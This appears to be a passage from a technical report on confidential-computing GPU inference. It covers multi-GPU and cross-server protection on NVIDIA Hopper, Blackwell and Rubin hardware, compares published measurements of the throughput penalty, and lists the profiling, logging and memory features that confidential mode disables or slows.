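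The server then launches the calculation. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates decode in a model with 36 layers and five matrix multiplications per layer. Each step needed about 181 launches, including the final stage that scores possible next tokens, and each launch had to pass separately through the encrypted command channel.

A CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the processor launches as one command, can replace nearly all of these submissions. But inference servers don't always record the whole step. vLLM, a widely used server, splits the recording at every attention layer, which uses information from earlier tokens. Asad and Grunseid estimate that this leaves about 185 submissions per step for a model with 9 billion parameters. Each adds a small fixed delay, and these delays strongly affect how much the protection slows inference.

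If the model is spread over several GPUs, they exchange partial results as they work through the layers. These results are calculated from the hospital's notes, so the link between the GPUs also needs protection.

At the end of the step, a copy engine encrypts the chosen token's number, which is only a few bytes, and places it in the bounce buffer. The driver decrypts it inside the virtual machine. The server then turns it into text and encrypts that text for the hospital. On an ordinary GPU, the server can let this copy run in the background while it prepares the next step. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that in confidential mode, the server often has to wait for the copy unless engineers change the serving software.

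### Models that need several GPUs

The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested each had 80 GB of memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, takes 140 GB, so it needs at least two of these GPUs. Operators often use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across the GPUs and requires them to exchange results at every layer. The results travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and through the switches connecting the GPUs.

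NVIDIA's first confidential software for Hopper allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. The company later added Protected PCIe, a mode in which one virtual machine controls all eight GPUs and four switches in a server. NVIDIA left NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted in this mode for speed. Without encryption hardware on the link, the sending GPU would have to encrypt its results into an unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU would have to copy and decrypt them. The attestation covers the configuration of both the switches and the GPUs, but the user still has to trust that nobody is tapping the links inside the server.

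The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, at close to the link's full speed according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Software support came later than the chips. In August 2025, the release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed Blackwell's B200 for confidential use with a single GPU only. A user in the same forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s were working with driver version 590, and Asad and Grunseid tested eight with version 595.

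| NVIDIA hardware | GPUs protected together | Traffic between CPU and GPU | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| B200 or B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software, every GPU in the server must be in confidential mode, and in a multi-GPU setup all of them must belong to one confidential virtual machine. A cloud company using this software therefore can't split an eight-GPU server into two protected four-GPU machines for different customers.

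Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs from the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole rack as one security domain. If it works as described, a model too large for eight GPUs could run without its data leaving the protected links.

### Which clouds rent protected multi-GPU machines

There is little public evidence that clouds rent out protected multi-GPU machines. The clearest case is Corvex, which on March 3, 2026 completed a production deployment of confidential B200 servers with encrypted traffic between GPUs, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*. Biderman and colleagues rented Azure machines with confidential H100s, but their prototype doesn't show that Azure protects several GPUs together.

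Vera Rubin is easier to find. Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026) reported that CoreWeave offered it in October 2026. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reported that Google Cloud planned to make it generally available in Europe in November. Buck's *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (2026) announced it for Amazon's cloud on December 1.

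Renting the hardware gets a customer this protection only if the cloud company switches on confidential mode, provides a confidential virtual machine and lets customers obtain the attestation. A buyer should ask for all three, and ask how many GPUs one virtual machine can use.

### Sending data to GPUs in other servers

Large services often spread one model, or different phases of inference, over several servers. They normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA blocks this method when confidential mode is on. The network card is outside the protected boundary, so allowing this access would expose the GPU's protected memory to a device that the operator controls.

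Data moving between GPUs on different servers has to take a longer route through both servers' CPU enclaves. The sending GPU encrypts the data for its own server's enclave, which passes it over the network to the other server's enclave. That enclave encrypts it again for the receiving GPU. Both servers use bounce buffers, with the same limit of one core per GPU. This makes it harder to run prefill and decode on separate servers, because the prefill server has to send the KV cache to the decode server.

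A standard called TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) should let a confidential virtual machine accept a device into its enclave, so that the driver no longer has to encrypt each copy in software. A trusted component on the CPU side first authenticates the device and checks its measurements, and the virtual machine then accepts or rejects it. If the device is accepted, the chips encrypt the PCIe link themselves. The device can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, while the processor's memory controls keep other devices out.

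If the GPU is the only device involved, TDISP would replace the bounce buffer between it and the CPU. For direct network transfers, the network card has to support TDISP too. The user would then have to trust the card and its firmware as part of the trusted computing base.

Some of the necessary hardware is already on sale. Intel's Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, Intel's version of the technology. Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must also support the link encryption.

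The software isn't finished. Driver 590 still offered only bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, according to NVIDIA's notes, which Gu and colleagues cite. Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and more is planned. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the support they needed was "not yet shipping" on their B200 system.

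Newer machines may already use TDISP. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus, and Windows Report's *Intel Confirms Xeon 6 SoCs Powers NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8 Systems* mentions encrypted paths between CPU and GPU in a smaller Rubin machine. But a system with bounce buffers also encrypts data on its way to the GPU, so neither report shows that these machines use TDISP.

### Accelerators from other makers

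Much less is public about protected inference on other makers' chips. Gu and colleagues cite 2023 research on building confidential computing into an IPU, an AI processor with a different design from a GPU, and a 2022 design for neural processing units. They note that researchers can usually change the hardware of such chips more freely than that of a commercial GPU. These projects show that native protection isn't limited to NVIDIA's architecture, but they aren't products that a hospital could rent.

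Closed hardware limited earlier GPU research. Graviton, from 2018, changed the part of the GPU that receives commands, and it could be tested only by emulation. HIX, from 2019, changed the connection between the CPU and GPU instead, but it didn't protect against someone physically tapping PCIe or the GPU's memory. Other designs aim to avoid hardware changes altogether. Honeycomb, from 2023, analyzes a GPU program before loading it to check that it will behave safely.

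An operator whose accelerators lack native protection can still use a bridged design. A buyer comparing such a service with one on NVIDIA hardware should ask whether the accelerator signs its own attestation and whether data is encrypted as it crosses the link to the accelerator.

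## How much speed does the protection cost?

Engineers measure how much protection slows a workload by running it with and without protection. The confidential-mode penalty is the share of throughput, usually measured in tokens per second, lost when protection is on. Published penalties range from about 1% to about 40%, with a few higher. This variation depends more on the serving software and the type of request than on the hardware.

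Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the broadest set of controlled comparisons, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. In each pair of runs, they kept the model, disks and GPUs the same and changed only the GPUs' confidential mode and the Intel TDX protection around the virtual machine.

On one GPU, protection cut the throughput of Qwen3-8B, a small model, by 34 to 39% on the standard version of SGLang, an open-source inference server. After Asad and Grunseid patched SGLang, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% across a range of loads. Larger models tend to lose less anyway, so these two results alone may exaggerate the patches' effect. But Asad and Grunseid also report that patching cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed.

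They tested several GPUs together with MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The model has about 229 billion parameters, of which about 6 billion are active at a time. With 1,024 input tokens, 2,048 output tokens and 32 requests in progress, it lost about 3% of its speed on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. When the answers were only 256 tokens long, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%. The hospital's requests resemble this short-answer case, since they pair long notes with short summaries.

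Even a large slowdown may matter more to the operator than to the user. With 64 requests in progress, Qwen3-8B on unpatched SGLang needed 8.28 milliseconds per token with the protection and 5.48 without it. A 300-token summary would therefore take about 2.5 seconds instead of 1.6. A doctor might not notice the difference, but the operator would need about 64% more GPUs to serve the same traffic.

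### A fixed delay on every command

Asad and Grunseid used a small test program to time single commands from the CPU to the GPU. Each took 3.45 microseconds with protection off and 15.7 with it on. Waiting for the GPU to finish its work took no longer with protection on.

To see what this does to a real server, they ran Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM with eight requests at a time. Each decode step produces one token per request, so the time per step follows from the throughput:

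- Protection off: 8 tokens ÷ 1,772 tokens per second = 4.51 milliseconds
- Protection on: 8 tokens ÷ 1,179 tokens per second = 6.79 milliseconds

The protected step takes about 2.28 milliseconds longer. About 185 commands at 12 microseconds each would add 2.2 milliseconds, so slower commands could account for nearly all of the difference. In general:

penalty = added time ÷ (normal step time + added time)

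Here the server loses 2.28 ÷ 6.79, or about 34%, of its throughput. Asad and Grunseid list the same result as "1.50×" because the step takes 50% longer. Reporting it that way can make the slowdown look worse.

The match between the 185 commands and the measured delay is weaker evidence than it looks. Asad and Grunseid got 185 by dividing the measured delay by 12 microseconds, then noted that it equals the number of commands they expected from vLLM. They don't describe counting the commands directly. Their imitation decode step, with about 181 commands, slowed by 3.7 milliseconds, while 12 microseconds per command would predict only 2.2.

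They treat 12 microseconds as a minimum because they measured about 31 microseconds per command with eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Verma and Drean (2026), who work for the enclave company Tinfoil, saw a similar jump on B300 GPUs, a faster version of the B200. They report in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the slowdown per command roughly doubled between one GPU and several, and that they could not explain why. On older H200 GPUs, the slowdown was about the same with one GPU as with several.

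### Fewer commands and bigger batches

CUDA graphs remove most of the delay by replacing many commands with one. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the complete decode step as one graph in their test program, protection lengthened the step only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Without a graph, protection lengthened it from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. vLLM falls between these cases because it records the step only in pieces. With graphs switched off, the vLLM test lost 48% of its throughput.

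Larger batches also reduce the slowdown. When a server handles more requests in each step, the GPU calculates for longer, but the CPU sends roughly the same number of commands. If a normal step took 20 milliseconds, the same 2.28-millisecond delay would reduce throughput by about 10%. Asad and Grunseid expect the delay to fall to about 15% of the step at the batch sizes that commercial services use, although they did not measure this on vLLM.

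Verma and Drean measured the effect of load by running the large model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unmodified vLLM. Protection increased the time between tokens by 118% with a single short request in progress and by 49% with 32 long requests. Model size matters for the same reason. On one H200, protection reduced throughput by 8% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and by 1% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

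A faster GPU tends to lose a larger share of its throughput, because it shortens the normal step but not the added delay. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran Qwen3.6-27B on vLLM with 128 concurrent requests. From their figures, protection reduced throughput by about 11% on an H200 and 21% on a B300. With protection on, the B300 was still faster than the H200.

Some methods for speeding up a model also work less well under protection. In speculative decoding, the server guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. This adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the slowdown from protection on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

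### The copy that holds up the next step

SGLang's 34 to 39% loss has another cause. In confidential mode, the copy that returns each step's tokens to the CPU can't run in the background. The CPU has to wait for it to finish before sending more work, and the GPU sits idle in the meantime.

With 64 requests in progress, Asad and Grunseid saw GPU utilization fall from 74% to 57%. The penalty rose with batch size, from 34.4% at 16 requests to 38.9% at 64.

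The GPU also drew less power while it waited, 543 watts instead of 687. But throughput fell further than power did, so each token took about 29% more GPU energy by Asad and Grunseid's figures. They nevertheless conclude that confidential mode doesn't affect energy use.

The most important patch adds an asynchronous copy worker, a separate CPU thread that waits for the copy while the main thread keeps scheduling work. NVIDIA also describes a change that extends CUDA graphs to prefill and another that fixes how the server chooses between versions of a GPU program. The server normally times each version and keeps the fastest, but confidential mode disables the usual GPU timers because they could leak information. With unreliable timings, the server may choose a slow version, so this change uses a different clock on the GPU.

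NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, with these patches on a B300 server. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on the number of requests and the length of the prompts. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is therefore closer to the best result than to the worst. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected baseline without symmetric memory, a setting that can speed up communication between GPUs. If that setting would have made the baseline faster, the real penalty is higher.

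### A different explanation for vLLM

Yin and Wang blame vLLM's slowdown on small copies from the CPU to the GPU. They profiled Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 with 128 requests in progress and found six such copies in every decode step. Each took about 1.4 milliseconds with protection on and 0.03 with it off. Six of them would add about 8 milliseconds, close to the 8.7-millisecond increase in time per token.

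They also ruled out slow commands as a cause, because turning off CUDA graphs slowed their tests equally with protection on and off. That conflicts with the direct timings by Asad and Grunseid and by Verma and Drean. Probably both kinds of delay exist, and which is larger depends on the software version and the load. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test with eight requests, the whole delay was 2.28 milliseconds, so copies can't have added 8 milliseconds there.

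The two explanations lead to different fixes. Yin and Wang tried several changes to the copies, but none made much difference. A setting that stops vLLM from overlapping one decode step with the next did help. The overlap normally saves time, but in confidential mode the copies queue up anyway, and managing them takes extra work.

| Qwen3.6-27B on one B300, 128 requests | Protection off | Protection on |
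|---|---|---|
| With overlap, the default | 4,522 tokens per second | 3,550 tokens per second |
| Without overlap | 4,153 tokens per second | 4,104 tokens per second |

In Yin and Wang's measurements, protection reduces speed by about 1% when neither the protected nor the unprotected run overlaps its steps. But an operator with an ordinary server would leave the overlap on, and moving from that server to the fastest protected setting in the table reduces speed by about 9%.

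The choice of baseline also explains one of Asad and Grunseid's low results. Nemotron-3-Super-120B lost only about 2% on unpatched SGLang. Each step of that model depends on the previous one in a way that forces SGLang to turn the overlap off, so the unprotected run had no overlap either.

A worker thread can restore part of the overlap on vLLM too. Yin and Wang wrote a patch of about 30 lines that brought protected throughput to within 8.3% of the normal server on a B300 with 512 requests in progress. They had to return the B300 before they could repeat that test. A version for the H200 raised protected throughput by 6 to 7%.

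### Traffic between GPUs

Software patches help less when a model runs on several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, the GPUs add up their partial results for each layer in an operation called an all-reduce. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured all-reduce speeds of 185 GB per second with protection off and 156 with it on, a loss of about 16%. They describe the loss as 10%, which doesn't match these figures. Small messages slowed much more, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

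Asad and Grunseid attribute these delays to NVLink encryption and consider them a limit of the hardware. Verma and Drean found evidence that encryption isn't the main cause for small messages. Protection added 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange on B300s, but it also added 9 to 13 microseconds on H200s, which don't encrypt NVLink traffic. They suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware does some extra setup for each exchange, which only NVIDIA could fix.

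In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs also have to add up their partial results themselves, which means sending more data to one another. The switches that connect the GPUs can normally do these additions, but in confidential mode they handle only ciphertext.

Operators can reduce this slowdown by splitting the model across fewer GPUs. Four GPUs running MiniMax-M2.7 reached 94% of the throughput of eight, with half the slowdown from the protection. An operator with eight GPUs could therefore run two copies of the model on four GPUs each and serve nearly twice as many requests at this load. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern with Kimi K2.6 on unmodified vLLM. With one request in progress, a four-way split kept 59% of its normal throughput and an eight-way split kept 46%. At 128 requests, the figures were 73% and 68%.

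Once the server has the patches, a multi-GPU model can lose more speed under heavy load than light load. Asad and Grunseid found no measurable penalty for MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs with one to eight requests in progress, but a 5.4% penalty with 64 or 128. They think communication takes up a larger share of each step as the load grows. In NVIDIA's tests with 1,024-token prompts, the penalty rose from 2.0% at 4 requests to 7.5% at 128, then fell to 4.6% at 256.

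### Why short answers and some long prompts cost more

In prefill, an all-reduce has to combine results for every token in the prompt. In decode, it combines results for just one new token per request, and Asad and Grunseid think the GPU does most of that while it is waiting for its own memory. The protection therefore slows prefill more than decode, and a request with a short answer has few decode steps to bring down its average slowdown.

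The tests used eight GPUs, with 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests in progress. The speed penalty fell from 14.4% for 256 output tokens to 10.1% for 512, 7.0% for 1,024 and 1.1% for 2,048. Each figure comes from a single run. Repeating the 2,048-token test five times in each of two sessions gave penalties of 3.6% and 2.8%, so the true penalty at that length is probably higher than 1.1%.

The effect of a longer prompt depends on how the operator divides the model. With tensor parallelism, a longer prompt means more data in each prefill all-reduce. With expert parallelism, each GPU holds different experts, and the GPUs send each token to the experts it needs. If each GPU also handles attention for its own set of requests, the attention layers need no all-reduce. Asad and Grunseid measured both arrangements with 256 output tokens and 32 requests in progress.

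| Input tokens | Penalty for MiniMax-M2.7, with attention split across GPUs | Penalty for Qwen3.5-397B, without that split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

In the first arrangement, a longer prompt makes prefill a bigger part of the request, and most of the traffic between GPUs occurs during prefill. In the second, the extra time per step stays roughly constant as the GPUs have more to calculate. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend the second arrangement for long prompts.

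The two columns also differ in model, number format and number of GPUs (four in the first, eight in the second), so the arrangement may not explain the whole difference. In another test, MiniMax-M2.7 split across eight GPUs had no measurable penalty with 32,000-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and only 16 requests in progress. The rise in the first column may apply mainly to long prompts with short answers. An operator serving the hospital should test with prompts and summaries of realistic length.

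### Results on Hopper GPUs

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, found average slowdowns below 9%, and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100. But that model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second with or without protection, so a delay of a few milliseconds per token barely affected its speed.

Newer results for the same generation of GPUs vary more. In July 2026, Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, tested Google Cloud machines with one H100 each (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*). They ran Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and kept a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever one finished.

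Protection reduced throughput by about 10 to 17% of the unprotected rate. The reported gaps of 11.5 to 20.2% are larger because each difference was divided by the lower, protected rate.

The protected server also reached its limit at a lower load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, its throughput levelled off at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. The unprotected server's throughput kept rising up to 40 requests and reached 1.01 per second. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without, because the protected server was already full and new requests had to queue. A loss of throughput that looks modest can therefore cause long waits if an operator plans capacity from tests at light load. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

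They also sent requests at a fixed rate and found that the average time to the first token rose by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures are harder to use. They sent Mistral-7B 10 requests per second, but it never completed more than about 1.5 per second in the other test. If the requests in the two tests were similar, most of the measured time was spent in a queue. The average wait of 280 seconds, even without protection, fits that explanation.

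In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) found a smaller penalty on an H100. They ran Llama2 7B with vLLM on a machine rented from Azure, and throughput fell by 4.4 to 7.5%, with the smallest losses at large batches and long prompts. They used a different cloud, processor and model from Wang and colleagues, who don't name their inference server, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

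Some of the highest overheads reported for Hopper come from *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from TU Dresden and two companies. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 using TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference software, with 128 input and 128 output tokens. They measured a throughput overhead of 62.8% for one request at a time, falling to 35.0% for batches of 64.

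Those figures probably overstate the share of throughput lost. The time between tokens rose by 73.9% with one request and 35.2% with 64. If the server had lost 35.0% of its throughput, the time between tokens would have risen by about 54%. Schambach and colleagues seem to have divided the drop in throughput by the protected rate, as Wang and colleagues did. If so, the loss is about 26 to 39%.

That is still high, partly because a small model with short prompts gives the GPU little to calculate between commands. The software was also old. Schambach and colleagues used TensorRT-LLM 0.17, while Verma and Drean used a 1.3 release with changes for confidential mode and measured a slowdown of about 1% on Blackwell. A buyer comparing penalties needs to know both the name and the version of the software.

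The table converts the main results to the same measure, the share of unprotected throughput lost.

| Study | GPU and software | Model and requests in progress | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unpatched SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7, 32, long answers | About 3% |
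| NVIDIA | B300 server, patched SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 | 1.0 to 7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, vLLM | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 | 21%, or 9% with one setting changed |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, vLLM | Kimi K2.6, 1 to 128 | 32 to 57% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, software not named | Two models, up to 100 | About 10 to 17% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, vLLM | Llama2 7B, various batches | 4.4 to 7.5% |
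| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, older TensorRT-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 to 64 | Probably 26 to 39% |

### Enclaves without a GPU

A small model can also run entirely on a CPU, which avoids the encrypted link to the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested this with Llama2 on Intel servers. They used TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and SGX, an older Intel enclave that protects a single program. They measured throughput and the time to produce each token, mostly with 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens.

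On one processor, SGX slowed inference by 4.8 to 6.2% and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7%. Part of TDX's slowdown comes from running in a virtual machine, since an ordinary virtual machine was already 1.8 to 5.4% slower than the bare server. Most of the rest seems to come from memory encryption. A CPU enclave's memory is encrypted, so the processor has to decrypt the weights as it reads them, whereas a GPU in NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't encrypt its own memory.

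Larger batches reduced TDX's penalty here too, because the processor did more calculation for each piece of data it read. Longer prompts also reduced it, up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the KV cache became so large that the processor had to fetch more data from memory, and the penalty rose again.

With two processors, TDX's penalty rose to between 12 and 24%, and SGX's overhead reached 230%. The link between the processors encrypts everything that crosses it, and the enclave software often put data in the memory attached to the wrong processor. The 70-billion-parameter Llama2 needed both processors and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which Chrapek and colleagues consider too slow for comfortable reading. A CPU enclave is therefore mainly an option for small models with light traffic.

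### How reliable the measurements are

Many of these authors have a commercial interest in the result. Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil all work on confidential AI, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Intel supported the ETH Zurich study and provided hardware. But the companies have also published unflattering figures, including Tinfoil's doubled delays and Confidential.ai's 39% loss. Their interest may affect which results they put in the headline more than which ones they publish. A company that tunes these systems also benefits from a large gap between the untuned and tuned figures.

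Most of the Blackwell figures come from one server per study and a single run per setting. Asad and Grunseid estimate that their single runs vary by about plus or minus 2 percentage points, which is as large as some of the penalties they report. With one request at a time, MiniMax-M2.7 appeared to run 2.4% faster with protection on, which must be noise. For the test with 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, they measured a penalty of 1.1% in one series and 4.8% in another. Only their repeated runs are reliable enough to show a difference as small as the one between 3% and 1.5%. Yin and Wang made single runs on the B300 and relied only on differences of 13% or more.

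Small testing mistakes can also exaggerate the penalty. Asad and Grunseid found that programs run before a test could leave a protected GPU in a bad state until the next reboot. One of their early tests showed a 16% penalty, which fell to 2% after a clean restart.

A speed comparison may mean very little if the protected and unprotected runs differ in other ways. Dong and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, measured 25.7 tokens per second for a small model inside a TDX enclave and 10.3 outside it. Encryption can't have more than doubled the model's speed. They ran the unprotected version in a container and the protected one in a virtual machine, and differences between those setups probably account for the result.

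Light traffic can also hide the penalty. Yin and Wang found a loss of only 1.1% when they sent a B300 just 1.19 requests per second. Both versions of the server could keep up with that rate, so the test doesn't show how many more requests the unprotected one could have handled.

Startup time is another gap in the evidence. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start. Schambach and colleagues timed attestation of the CPU and GPU at 1.16 seconds, but they ran the verifier on the same machine to avoid network delays.

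None of these studies measured a model running across several protected servers, which is how many large services work. Asad and Grunseid did not test prefill and decode on separate servers either. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier research in which data moved between confidential H100 machines at 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. Operators who plan to split a model across servers will have to measure the slowdown themselves.

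## Which serving features and tools stop working?

Engineers who run an ordinary inference server can trace what the GPU does, log in to a faulty machine, and read the request that made it crash. These tools copy information out of the server, which confidential inference has to prevent, so NVIDIA or the operator disables many of them. Other features still work but run more slowly because they send a lot of data over the encrypted link between CPU and GPU. Customers of an ordinary API don't use most of these tools and features directly.

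| Tool or feature | With protection on | What an API customer does about it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU profilers | Disabled | Nothing |
| GPU event timers | Unreliable | Nothing |
| GPU performance counters | Available only in a debug mode | Nothing |
| Memory dumps | Blocked | Nothing |
| Remote shells | Removed or blocked | Nothing |
| Request logs | Off by default | Reads the provider's retention terms |
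| Pinned memory | Refused or slow | Nothing |
| KV cache in CPU memory | Slow | Nothing |
| Streaming weights | Slow | Nothing |
| Prefill and decode on separate machines | Slower and harder to set up | Nothing |
| Swapping models on one GPU | Slow | Names another model in the request |

### Profilers and performance counters

A profiler records what the GPU does and how long each operation takes. Of NVIDIA's two main profilers, Nsight Systems draws a timeline of the whole server and Nsight Compute examines single kernels. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, Nsight Compute can't be used in any confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid report that Nsight Systems still starts but turns off GPU tracing, so engineers see only the CPU's activity.

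NVIDIA disables this tracing because a detailed record of the GPU's activity can reveal information about the data. Performance counters, which tally events inside the chip, carry the same risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone could use counters or memory dumps to bypass the accelerator's protection.

Engineers can get the counters back by starting the GPU in devtools mode, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* A GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes, so the mode belongs on a test machine with invented prompts. Asad and Grunseid used a debug mode to time individual commands, but it slowed the server, so they measured throughput in separate runs.

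On production machines, Asad and Grunseid recommend profiling the CPU, adding labels to the server's code to time each stage, and measuring total throughput. The CPU's system calls are also still visible inside the confidential virtual machine, and the two used these calls to trace the extra delay to the encrypted command channel.

### How a bad timer selects a slow kernel

To time a piece of GPU work, a program normally puts markers called events in the command queue before and after it, then calls the driver to get the time between them. NVIDIA's operations guide lists this call as "Inaccurate. Not recommended" in confidential mode, where the reported time can even be negative.

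This matters even if no engineer looks at the timings, because inference software uses them to configure itself. A library such as FlashInfer has several kernels that do the same calculation. The fastest one depends on the size of the matrices, so an autotuner times them at startup.

Suppose kernel A takes 40 microseconds and kernel B takes 60. If the event timer reports 50 for A and −5 for B, the autotuner picks B. The model still gives correct answers, so no error appears. If the same mistake affected all 180 matrix multiplications in a decode step, each step would take 3.6 milliseconds longer. A profiler would normally expose the problem, but it doesn't work here either.

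NVIDIA's patch for FlashInfer avoids the problem by reading the GPU's global timer instead. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list event timing among the features that a later release might enable.

### Shells, memory dumps and request logs

An administrator logged in to the confidential virtual machine could read the hospital's decrypted notes. *OpenPcc* therefore leaves remote login, the command shell, privileged accounts and the package manager out of its image, and keeps open only the port for inference and attestation.

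A memory dump taken inside the enclave could include prompts, keys and weights. In NVIDIA's acceptance tests, staff try to open a shell, attach a debugger and dump memory. Each attempt should fail or go through an emergency procedure that doesn't expose the model or its keys.

Request logging has to be prevented through configuration because the hardware doesn't block it. NVIDIA recommends turning off prompt and answer logging by default. In its scheme, the model provider decides which events the program reports and the platform operator decides whether to collect them, so a mistake by the model provider could still put a prompt in the monitoring system.

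### Finding a fault without seeing the prompt

Suppose the hospital reports that summaries of long notes stop mid-sentence. An engineer on an ordinary service might look up the failed request and rerun it with a debugger attached. On a confidential service, the engineer has to work from metrics. NVIDIA's rule for these is "enough signal to debug availability, not enough to reconstruct confidential payloads".

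The operator can collect throughput, latency, GPU utilization and errors from inside the enclave, as long as the error messages don't quote the prompt. It can collect the state of the hardware, firmware and network from the host. Attestation records add the image version, the policy version and the reason for any refusal. NVIDIA keeps customer data, keys and the names of confidential models out of these records.

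The engineer might find that the errors began with the latest image. They would then write artificial notes of similar length and run them on a test machine in devtools mode. If these notes don't reproduce the fault, the hospital may have to find a harmless example or agree to share a real one. This takes longer, and some faults may never be explained.

Some of this difficulty comes with any strict privacy promise. A provider that offers zero data retention also has no stored prompts to look up later, but it can still attach a debugger to a live server and, if its contract allows, temporarily turn on detailed logging.

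If a machine won't start, the error message has to be specific, because nobody can log in to investigate. NVIDIA wants each error message to include the cause, such as an expired certificate, a GPU that isn't in confidential mode, or a mismatched image.

### Pinned memory and the KV cache

Inference servers often use pinned memory, which is CPU memory that the operating system doesn't move. The GPU can fetch data from it directly, which is normally the fastest way to copy. In confidential mode, the GPU can't read the enclave's memory, so pinning no longer makes direct copying possible. NVIDIA's software rejects requests to pin memory that a program has already allocated.

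Programs can still allocate new pinned memory in confidential mode, but copying from it is slow. On a B300, Verma and Drean found that pinned copies to the GPU slowed from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11. Copies from ordinary memory slowed only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB per second, making them faster than pinned copies. Verma and Drean suspect that NVIDIA has not optimized pinned copies for confidential mode. TensorRT-LLM now replaces some pinned memory with ordinary memory when this mode is on.

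Slow copies also affect the KV cache. When GPU memory runs short, a server may move the cache of an idle conversation to CPU memory and bring it back later. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B stores about 0.33 MB per token at two bytes per number, so 8,000 tokens of hospital notes take up about 2.6 GB. Copying that in one direction takes 0.26 seconds with protection, at 10 GB per second, compared with 0.05 seconds at the 51.6 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured without it. Discarding the cache and running prefill again may sometimes be quicker.

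Streaming weights is worse. The server keeps part of the model in CPU memory and copies each layer to the GPU when needed, so the copying repeats throughout the answer. If 20 GB of weights had to cross the link for every decode step, the copying alone would take about 0.4 seconds per step without protection and 2 seconds at 10 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid advise operators to keep both the weights and the KV cache on the GPU.

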